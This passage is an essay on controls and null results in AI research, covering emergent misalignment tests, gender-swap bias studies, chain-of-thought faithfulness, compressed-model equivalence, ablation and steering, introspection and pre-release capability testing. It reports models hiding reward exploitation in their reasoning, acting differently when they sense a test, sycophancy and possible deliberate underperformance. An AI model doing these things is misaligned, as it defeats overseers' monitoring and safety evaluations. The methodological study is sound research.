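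Domingues and colleagues built a broader test to address some of these problems. It has 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fine-tuned model, they removed prompts that overlapped with its training topic and measured capability and refusal separately. They found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can differ greatly in which behaviours changed.

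However, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, and training runs can differ widely. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models from some runs never claimed to be Hitler under a certain prompt, while models from other runs did so up to 90% of the time. Domingues and colleagues gave each control the same random seed as its matched model, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the same seed can have different effects on different training data. A behaviour may therefore seem unaffected in their test only because of the particular run.

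### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Experiments that change prompts need controls too. In counterfactual prompting, researchers change one detail of a prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) used this method on 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. When they swapped the gender, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Without a control, that looks like strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

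But swapping the gender also changes the wording, and models often respond to trivial changes in wording. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how often the model changed its answer when they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same. They matched the share of words changed to that of the gender swap, because in a separate experiment larger paraphrases changed more answers. The paraphrases changed 14.1% of answers.

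With this baseline, the estimated effect of gender falls from 14.9 points to 0.8 points, which is not significant (one-sided p = 0.27). The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% interval from about −2 to +3 points. An excess of three points would be about a fifth of all the changed answers. The result would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of about three points or more.

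A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer less often, but here the difference was significant:

| Model | Gender swap | Paraphrase | Difference | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.04 |

The two differences are only 0.6 points apart, with a standard error of roughly 1.5, and the test of the smaller model had less than a 30% chance of detecting an excess of 1.4 points. These results therefore don't show that only the larger model is sensitive to gender.

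The paraphrase baseline can also hide an effect if the paraphrases are not neutral. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even a small rewording of a medical case can change its emphasis. If it does, the baseline is too high, and a real effect of gender has to be larger to be detected.

#### Flip rates and the direction of an effect

A count of changed answers also doesn't show which way they changed. Suppose paraphrasing shifts answers about equally towards and away from a diagnosis, while changing a patient from male to female mostly shifts them away from it. Both could change the same number of answers, even though only the change of sex biases them.

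Yang and colleagues also asked models whether short biographies described professors or nurses, and swapped the gender in each. In a set of 1,724 biographies, the swap changed the smaller model's answer only 0.3 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, which was not significant (p = 0.09). But swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.55, with a p-value far below any conventional threshold. The gap between the two answers was usually too large for this shift to change which one the model gave, so counting only changed answers would have missed a clear bias.

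The medical result above is less vulnerable to the problem of unchanged choices, because Yang and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer. For the smaller model, gender swaps changed these probabilities no more than paraphrases did, within the noise, but the comparison did not test whether the swaps shifted them in a consistent direction.

#### A re-analysis with 120 tests

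Yang and colleagues also re-examined a study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style when deciding how to treat patients. Against the paraphrase baseline, only five of 120 tests were significant. All five were for one model and involved "colourful" language, such as exclamations, rather than gender.

The number 120 makes this look like stronger evidence against an effect than it is. The tests used only 100 medical cases and a strict significance threshold of about 0.004. Seventy-two of the tests used measures based on the final yes-or-no answers, and these measures had almost no power in the researchers' simulations. On one question, the smaller model said yes in 99 of 100 cases, which is near the ceiling.

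As a positive control, the researchers swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male. The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, so the method can detect a very large effect. This is only weak evidence that it could detect a subtle bias in treatment.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to detect problems by reading it. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

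Like the contextual cuing results, this is a single dissociation, and it raises the same question about the sensitivity of the test.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose to 74.8%. Young attributes the increase to the more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

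#### Detecting an acknowledgement

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how researchers detect it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied two methods to the same 10,276 cases. One searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the answer depended on the hint.

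| Type of hint | Cases | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

When the hint was an expert's opinion, the methods agreed that it went unacknowledged in fewer than 3% of cases. In most of the other cases that Sonnet marked as unacknowledged, the reasoning did mention the expert, but Sonnet classified the answer as not depending on the expert's opinion.

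The result also depends on which text researchers examine. In a rougher search for key phrases, Young found an average acknowledgement rate of about 87.5% in the models' reasoning but only 28.6% in their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers, so someone who read only the answers would conclude that it never disclosed the hint.

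#### Answers that would have changed anyway

In some cases, the hint may not have influenced the answer. Young counts a hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer. But the paraphrase experiment showed that a model can change about 14% of its answers after a trivial rewording. If a third of such changes happened to land on the hinted option, about 5% of all questions would wrongly count as influenced, and the model would have no influence to acknowledge on them.

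For most types of hint, such coincidences would have only a modest effect. But the hint about an earlier answer changed only about 11% of answers, so coincidences could account for almost half of those changes. This hint also had the lowest acknowledgement rate, as judged by Sonnet. The estimate is rough because the 14% comes from a different model and different questions. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to each question would show how often such coincidences happen.

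#### What silence shows about the reasoning

If a hint really changed the answer and the reasoning really didn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete, and a person checking it for that influence would miss it. This is a serious problem if developers want to catch the influence, as they would with an attempt to satisfy a grader instead of solving the problem. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

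Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still help produce the answer. For example, being told that an expert favours option C might make a model look harder for arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports evidence that hints can act through reasoning that doesn't mention them.

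In one of their tests, they replaced such reasoning with three dots and asked the model to answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning mattered in those cases. The unchanged answers are harder to interpret because the hint was still in the prompt. The model could have reached the same answer directly, even if it had originally relied on the reasoning.

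Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to the same question. Given a hint from a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They interpret this as evidence that explanations omitting the hint were often incomplete rather than unfaithful. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the chance of at least one mention can only rise with more attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per attempt would be enough to reach nearly 90%. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone monitoring a model in use normally sees only one attempt.

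Extra attempts made little difference for two less noticeable hints. Overall, an unmentioned hint is good evidence that the explanation leaves something out, but not that the model is concealing the hint or that it produces its answers and explanations by separate processes.

### Compressed models and "no loss of quality"

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. They then test it on a benchmark and report that it is about as accurate as the original. Unlike the researchers in the previous experiments, they want a null result.

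*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited claims of this kind. Singh fixed the search rules in advance and found 17 claims in research papers, model documentation and vendors' technical material. One turned out not to meet the rules, leaving 16.

None of the 16 sources set an equivalence margin in advance or released the question-by-question results that outsiders would need to check its claim. Ten described the loss only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. Five claims couldn't be assessed numerically, four because basic information was missing and one because it used a score that didn't fit Singh's method.

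For the remaining 11 claims, Singh checked whether the benchmark was large enough to show equivalence within two percentage points. Only the benchmark in the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method was too small, with 1,838 questions when 2,010 were needed. Even that result depended on an estimate of how often the compressed and original models disagreed, because the paper didn't report the rate. Most of the claims Singh could assess therefore had large enough benchmarks, and the usual fault was that the papers didn't specify what difference would be too large or include a test for it.

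#### How many questions an equivalence claim needs

The number of questions depends on the disagreement rate, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If d is this rate and m is the margin, Singh's formula is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Singh describes this as giving 80% power when the two models are really equally accurate. That is correct for ruling out a loss larger than the margin. But an equivalence test must also rule out a gain larger than the margin, and the chance of passing both parts is only 60%. For 80%, 0.842 should be 1.282, which raises the requirement by about 39%. These are the figures for a two-point margin:

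| Benchmark | Typical disagreement | Singh's requirement | Requirement for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All benchmarks together | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

With this correction, the GPTQ paper would need about 2,780 questions, so its shortfall is larger than Singh reports. The other ten claims met Singh's requirement even for a one-point margin, which takes four times as many questions. The correction therefore doesn't affect them at typical disagreement rates.

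Some popular benchmarks are too small for this purpose. GPQA Diamond, which Young used, has only 198 science questions. At the disagreement rate in the table, it could support a margin of about four and a half points, but not two points.

The requirement also assumes that compression has no effect on average accuracy. If compression actually lowered accuracy by one point, showing that the loss was below two points would take roughly three times as many questions as the last column gives.

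#### Results that show neither equivalence nor a difference

Singh also analysed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed and original models, each on one task. Most were inconclusive:

| Source | Comparisons | Equivalent within two points | Significantly different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community releases of older models | 1,398 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| One vendor's newer releases | 309 | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

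The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few differences were both significant and small enough to count as equivalent. The newer releases have fewer detectable differences, but most of these comparisons still can't show that the models are equally accurate.

Even a successful equivalence test of average accuracy can miss many changes in individual answers. In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed and original models had the same score, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression changed 17% of the answers from right to wrong and the same share from wrong to right. A larger benchmark would measure the average more precisely but would not reveal these opposite changes, so researchers have to count them separately.

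These changed answers don't necessarily mean that compression did anything unusual to the model. As with gender swaps, researchers and developers would need to know how many answers change after something trivial, such as a paraphrase, before blaming compression. The changes may matter either way to a user who relies on particular answers.

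## Experiments that alter a model's internal processing

Compression changes a whole model slightly, but researchers can also interfere with one part of a model while it runs. This is the closest equivalent in AI research to studying brain injuries.

### Ablation and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. A typical layer has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each word. Activations are the numbers these components produce while the model runs.

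In an ablation, researchers disable a component by overwriting its activations, then test what the model can no longer do. In steering, they push the model towards a behaviour such as honesty by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the activations at some layer. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Both methods can cause damage unrelated to the component's function. The simplest ablation sets activations to zero. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, activations are seldom zero in normal use, so later layers receive input unlike any in training, and this alone may lower performance. Replacing an activation with its average is less harmful. Replacing the activation with the same component's activation on another prompt avoids the problem.

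Hanna and colleagues use this point to criticise a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which looked for a "language network" inside models. The study selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and found that setting them to zero harmed the models' performance. But a few neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences tends to select them. Even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance, so the harm might have occurred even if the selected neurons had no special role in language.

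Researchers can check for generic damage by making a random intervention of the same size. If disabling 1,000 selected neurons lowers a grammar score by 30 points, and disabling 1,000 random neurons lowers it by 25, most of the damage is generic. The random intervention is a control, like the paraphrases in the gender-swap experiment.

Researchers can match the size of a random control intervention to the real one by the number of neurons, the numerical size of the change, or how much the intervention alters the model's output on unrelated text. If the selected neurons include a few with enormous activations, a random set with the same number of neurons is too weak a control. A random intervention that disturbs the model more than the real one can hide a specific effect.

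### Grammar and reasoning

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a network for language that is separate from the regions used for reasoning. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues made a related distinction for AI models between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, as in making a verb agree with its subject, and functional competence, which is using language to do things such as reason or recall facts. They suggested that models might do better at functional tasks if they kept the two as separate as the brain does.

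Hanna and colleagues tested whether five open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, had developed this separation by themselves. For each of ten main tasks, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform the task. To test a circuit, they kept its activations normal and gave every other connection activations from a prompt that called for a different answer. A circuit qualified if it retained at least 85% of the full model's performance. On average, the circuits contained a few per cent of a model's connections.

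They then compared the circuits using two measures. The first is overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The second is the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit retains.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance retained |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 11% |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 14% |
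| One of each | 0.11 | 1% or 5%, depending on the direction |

Formal tasks share hardly more connections with each other than with functional tasks, so the overlap figures give little evidence of a separation. The second measure, which grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, did separate the two kinds, with all the formal tasks in one group. Hanna and colleagues regard the second measure as valid because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, whereas overlap counts all connections equally.

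Two of the tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, are almost the same, so they serve as a rough positive control for overlap. Their circuits have an overlap of only 0.43, which means they would share about 60% of their connections if they were the same size. Low overlap is therefore normal even for closely related tasks, and it is weak evidence that two tasks use different mechanisms.

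The second measure has the opposite weakness. A circuit may fail at another task because it lacks one essential part, even if the two tasks share nearly everything else, as in Chater's example of allergies to prawns and peanuts. Scores are also low within each group. The circuit for one formal task typically retains only 11% of the performance on another, so the models don't seem to have a single mechanism for grammar. The results fit a difference of degree better than two separate modules.

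A lesion study from October 2026 also found a mixture, with many attention heads involved in both of the language impairments it produced. This overlap doesn't show that the impairments have the same cause, because two tasks can use the same components but depend on them to different degrees, as in Glymour's example.

### A network that repeats words

People seem to have two ways of repeating a word they hear. They can retrieve a familiar word from memory, or they can convert the sounds directly into speech, which also works for invented words such as "quab". Some patients' errors suggest damage to the first process, while others' suggest damage to the second.

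In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to repeat 30,000 English words and then disabled its units one at a time. Every damaged network made similar numbers of errors on real and invented words, with somewhat more on invented words. Dager and colleagues describe this as a single dissociation at most. If the network had developed two routes, disabling some units might have caused more errors on real words, and disabling others more errors on invented words.

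Task difficulty also predicts this dissociation. Before the damage, the network repeated all the real words correctly, because it had trained on them, but only 97.25% of the invented ones. Finding a unit whose loss harmed the easier real words more would have been much better evidence for two routes.

The failure to find such a unit is only weak evidence against the routes. Most of the damaged networks still made errors on fewer than 20% of words, so the network could usually process most words without any one unit. If each route were spread over many units, disabling units one at a time might never reveal it. The researchers acknowledge that their result is not evidence that the routes are absent.

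One unit was far more important than most. Without it, the network made errors on up to 80% of both real and invented words, which looks like general damage. Dager and colleagues examined the errors and found that the network was stopping too early, so it failed mainly on long words. This fault was quite specific, and comparing real and invented words could not have revealed it.

### Self-repair

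A model may have been using a component even if disabling it leaves the output unchanged, because another component may compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that this self-repair means even a strong intervention on an active component may have little effect on the output.

Suppose a model's score for the correct answer is 10. Component A contributes 4, component B contributes 1, and the rest of the model contributes 5. When researchers disable A, B receives different input and increases its contribution to 4:

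| | A | B | Rest of the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| A disabled | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The total falls by only 1, although A was contributing 4. The ablation correctly measures how much the model needs A when B is available, but it underestimates how much A contributed before the ablation. Similarly, Chater's person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left, but this doesn't mean that they normally do.

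Researchers could disable A and B together, but they have to know that B is the backup. A model with 1,000 attention heads has about 500,000 pairs of heads, and a backup may involve more than one head. Researchers can also check whether disabling A changes the activity of other components, which would have exposed B in the example even though the output barely changed.

The circuit method of Hanna and colleagues deals with part of the problem. It gives everything outside the circuit activations from a different prompt, so a backup there can't respond normally and produce the correct answer. If the circuit still performs the task, it must be enough by itself, though other parts of the model might also be able to perform the task.

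If disabling a component leaves a model's output unchanged, that is better evidence that the model can do without the component than that the component plays no role. Suppose a developer disables a component it suspects of causing deception, and the deception score stays at 20%. The developer has learned that disabling the component does not fix the problem, but the component may still have been producing the deception beforehand.

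### SteerCheck

Steering studies usually aim for a positive result, but they also need to show that the chosen direction matters. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction intended to make Qwen3-14B, an open model, less sycophantic. They compared it with three kinds of random direction, adjusting the strength of each so that all changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

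The first kind of direction was completely random. The second was random within the model's main patterns of activity. The third was closest to the real direction, which is the average difference in activations between paired examples. It was the same average, recalculated after randomly reversing some of the pairs.

| Comparison directions | Number with a larger effect than the real one | Adjusted p-value | Closely aligned with the real direction |
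|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the main patterns | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Pairs randomly reversed | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The last column gives the share with a cosine of at least 0.5. Cosine measures how similar two directions are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

Random directions had, on average, about a quarter of the real direction's effect. A researcher without this control would have credited the whole effect to the chosen direction. But outperforming random directions is a weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly always almost perpendicular to the real one. Directions whose cosine with the real direction was only about 0.3 had 73% of its effect. The comparison shows that the effect depends on the direction, but not that the chosen direction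 is the only one that works, or even an unusual one.

The researchers set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the real direction failed the third comparison. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the four directions that beat it were nearly copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. A control that retains so much of the treatment can hide a specific effect. Luo and colleagues kept the original verdict but recommend reporting how similar control directions are to the real one.

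#### Showing that the test can be passed

The second part of the full test covered the prompts where steering worked least well. The real direction failed this part against all three kinds of random direction. Luo and colleagues call the result a "failure to establish, not evidence of absence", because they had not measured this part's sensitivity.

An earlier version of the test was impossible to pass because it used only 100 random directions of each kind. Even if the real direction had beaten all of them, the p-value after correcting for three comparisons would have been about 0.03, above the threshold of 0.01. A failure would therefore have been uninformative. Using 320 directions made a pass possible.

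After testing sycophancy, Luo and colleagues ran the full test on two other behaviours as positive controls, using Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering towards continuing English text in French passed in both models. Steering away from toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The researchers present these controls first because readers can't interpret a failure until they know that a pass is possible.

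Three of the four positive controls passed, so the test can be passed, but this doesn't show that it would have detected a moderate effect on sycophancy. Switching to French is a large and obvious change, and the positive controls used 512 test items instead of 128. None of the three passes was robust to a slight departure from the assumptions behind the random reversals.

Another check used 64 facts and two versions of each prompt, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in both models and on both measures. An ordinary test of sycophancy would include only that version, so all four results would have looked like improvements in truthfulness. But when the user was right, steering lowered the score by more than 0.10 in three of the four cases. In those three, it seems to have made the model oppose users in general.

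### Evaluation awareness and refusal

In earlier experiments, a model refused fewer harmful requests when researchers steered it away from evaluation awareness. This suggests that the model had been refusing partly because it thought it was being tested, although the steering might also have weakened refusal directly.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Their intervention cut the share of responses whose written reasoning mentioned being tested from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

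The missing statements can't be the whole explanation. On questions where QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, its refusal rate still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. A matched intervention on random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues estimated how much of the overall fall came about in each of three ways:

| Route | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
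| Loss of statements about being tested | 4–10% |
| A component shared with refusal | 48–57% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The ranges cover interventions of different sizes. The confidence intervals for the first row include zero, so statements about being tested may have had no effect on refusal. If anything, the estimate of 4–10% is probably too high, because the intervention also weakened unstated awareness in the responses that had contained a statement. The shared component is a part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. When the researchers preserved it, about half of the lost refusals returned, but statements about being tested remained rare.

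The third row is the hardest to interpret. The researchers looked for unstated awareness with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. Before the model began reasoning, the intervention lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but a matched random intervention lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the apparent loss of awareness could therefore be due to generic disturbance.

The size of the intervention also mattered. On one benchmark, the smallest intervention greatly reduced statements about being tested but left refusals almost unchanged. If the researchers had tested only that intervention, they would have found a single dissociation and might have concluded that the two behaviours were separate. Larger interventions reduced both. This is the pattern Teuber worried about, in which one behaviour is more vulnerable than the other. However, larger interventions also affect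 more neurons, some of which may have little to do with awareness.

The breakdown comes from one model and one benchmark, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the result casts doubt on a common inference. If a model refuses less after researchers suppress its evaluation awareness, they can't tell from the size of the drop how much of its earlier caution was due to recognizing the test.

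### Asking models about their own processing

Oversight would be easier if models could report what happens inside them. In 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether they can by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. According to Ferrara's summary, large models sometimes reported that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials without an added concept, the production models never claimed to notice one.

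Ferrara looked for a similar ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found none. The experiments altered a model's processing in some runs and left it unchanged in others, called sham runs. In each run, the model had to report whether its processing had changed.

The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a real alteration gets a higher detection score than a sham, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007.

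Ferrara used an equivalence test to put the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points (an AUROC below 0.5015). Like Zhang and Yang, Ferrara calculated this margin from the data instead of fixing it in advance. But almost any reasonable margin would be larger, since nobody could monitor a model with a signal that weak.

#### The checks behind the null result

Two further checks make this null result better supported than most in the field. The first is a positive control. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to report alterations answered correctly on all 100 real alterations and all 100 shams, even though the test used directions that were not in its training. The method can therefore detect a model that reports accurately.

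The second check uses a probe to show that there was information to report. At the altered layer, the probe correctly classified 95.8% of held-out cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. In later layers, closer to the output, it made no errors on 48 cases. Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the model's internal state but is lost before the model puts it into words.

The comparison between the probe and the models' reports is slightly unfair to the models, because the probe learned from 144 labelled examples and the models had to answer without any. The copy fine-tuned on 800 examples answered perfectly. The results are strong evidence that these models don't report such alterations without training, but not that they lack any internal access to them.

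#### Why the bound is so narrow

The bound of 0.15 points comes from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and both rarely changed their answers. In a smaller set of runs, every readable answer from Qwen indicated no change, which is the floor of the scale. Mistral's answers were close to the ceiling, indicating a change for 94.9% of real alterations and 89.5% of shams.

Models that always give the same answer produce a very precise estimate of no difference. Over the 11,216 pairs, the models claimed a change 0.14 percentage points more often after a real alteration, a net difference of about 16 pairs. If their answers had been evenly split between yes and no, the standard error would have been about 15 times as large. The narrow bound is good evidence that an overseer who asks these models this question will learn almost nothing, but much weaker evidence about what the models could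 report if the question made them less inclined to give the same answer every time.

The bound also depends on how unreadable answers are scored. The models gave unreadable answers more often after real alterations than after shams, and Ferrara left out pairs that contained one. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change moved the result from slightly above chance to below it, a shift 32 times the size of the original estimate. Neither result suggests that the models can detect alterations, but the equivalence bound covers only sampling uncertainty, not uncertainty from the choice of scoring method.

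There is much less evidence about the other six models, which each contributed between 10 and 88 pairs to the comparison of all eight. With 88 pairs, a model whose answers varied would have needed an AUROC of roughly 0.6 for the study to be likely to detect its ability.

One of these six, GLM-4-9B, complicates the finding. It claimed a change in 6.7% of targeted alterations and 4.5% of shams, no clear difference, but in 38% of runs with an added random direction. So its answers can respond to some changes in its processing, but not to the targeted ones. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general and not as knowledge of what was altered. That may be right, but a report of a general disturbance is still a report about the model's own processing. Alternatively, the random direction may have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Asking it an unrelated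 question whose answer is clearly no would help to distinguish these explanations.

#### An answer that stayed the same while confidence fell

Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 86% after sham alterations and 62% after real ones. Using confidence to distinguish real alterations from shams gave an AUROC of 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.572 to 0.723. Someone who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have missed this difference.

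Ferrara describes a dissociation between two channels of the same report, the model's yes-or-no answer and its confidence in that answer, but a single variable can explain it. Suppose the model assigns a probability to something having changed, and answers yes only when that probability passes 50%. If an alteration raises the probability from 14% to 38%, the model's confidence in "no" falls from 86% to 62%, but its answer stays the same. The yes-or-no answer can therefore miss a change that affects the confidence.

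The fall in confidence may not involve introspection. Disturbing the model's processing might make it less confident about any question, just as a dizzy person may become less sure of their answers without knowing why. Measuring the model's confidence on unrelated questions during the same alteration would be a useful control.

The finding is also less certain than its interval suggests. It was the largest of eight estimates, although that alone would not account for it. More importantly, the interval was calculated as if every answer were independent, but the roughly 190 answers came from only 24 questions, each used several times. If the repeated runs were nearly identical, the interval could be up to twice as wide, and at that width it would just reach 0.5.

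#### Comparing the results with Lindsey's

These results don't directly contradict Lindsey's. Lindsey tested large production models, while Ferrara tested none above 15 billion parameters. They also altered the models differently. Lindsey added concepts that a model could name, while Ferrara mostly disabled or rescaled parts of the processing, which gave the models no concept to name. A model might detect an added concept, such as the sea, but not a weakened attention head.

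An attempt to replicate Lindsey's findings on Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open model than any of Ferrara's, also failed. This suggests that size alone may not be enough to produce the ability. But how much the failure counts against Lindsey's findings depends on whether the test could have detected the ability in that model.

Lindsey's positive findings may also have other explanations. There were no false reports in 100 trials, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 3%, so even occasional correct reports are hard to attribute to chance. However, Ferrara cites later work suggesting that adding a direction can itself make a model more likely to say yes, and that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. Sham runs add nothing, so they can't rule out either possibility. A general tendency to say yes is less able to explain why a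 model names the right concept, but the added direction might make the model more likely to produce the corresponding word.

The way researchers elicit answers can also produce a null result. Qwen3-14B writes out its reasoning before answering, and it usually reached its 128-token limit before it gave an answer. It gave only five readable answers in 384 trials, so Ferrara excluded it. Counting the missing answers as failures to detect an alteration would have produced a null result caused by the length limit. Ferrara also planned to test whether models would mention an alteration without being asked, but the prompt led them to discuss the benchmark question instead, so that experiment provides no evidence either way.

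## Pre-release tests and usage records that find no dangerous behaviour

Ferrara's experiment nearly produced a false null result because a length limit cut off Qwen3-14B's answers. Accidents like this can also make a model look safer than it is. Before a release, developers test whether a model can do dangerous things and whether it tends to misbehave. A low score on the capability tests and no observed misbehaviour on the others are both null results, and developers cite them as reasons to release the model.

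### Low scores and the choice of harness

A model needs a harness to do a task with many steps. The harness is the software that gives the model information, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. It is part of elicitation, along with the prompts, budget and training that testers use to draw out what a model can do.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026 its maker, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carried forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

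| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, from the same model on the same benchmark. Someone who had tried only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5%.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra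 confirm that such settings can greatly affect them.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare all models under the same minimal conditions. That makes sense for deciding which model is better. But a safety tester usually wants to know what a determined user could get a model to do, and a score from one harness is only a lower limit on that.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how this affects a release decision. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. Reflection tested it on 50 hacking challenges, using a harness not tuned for cyber-security. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, and it failed the only expert challenge. Reflection says that a better harness could raise the score materially, but considers the drop from medium to hard challenges too large for this to change its conclusion.

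That may be right, but it is a judgement about a harness that Reflection had not tried. The failure on the expert challenge adds very little evidence, because even a model that could solve 90% of such challenges would have a 10% chance of failing a single one.

The number of attempts matters too. In a test of whether models could design DNA sequences that get past screening software, Beam scored 27.9% on average and came eleventh out of 13 models. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. The second score is more relevant to an attacker who can recognise a good attempt.

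Refusals can also lower a capability score. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions in one advanced biology test, and leaving these out raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. That difference is small, but on three other biology tests Reflection marked refusals as wrong answers without recording how many there were. Users of an open-weight model may be able to remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case a better harness might not reveal what it can do.

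### Faulty items and scoring rules

Some low scores come from errors in the test. Suppose a programming benchmark has 100 tasks, and the program that checks the answers rejects correct solutions to 18 of them. A model that solved every task would score 82%. Running the benchmark again would not correct the score, because the checker would reject solutions to the same 18 tasks each time.

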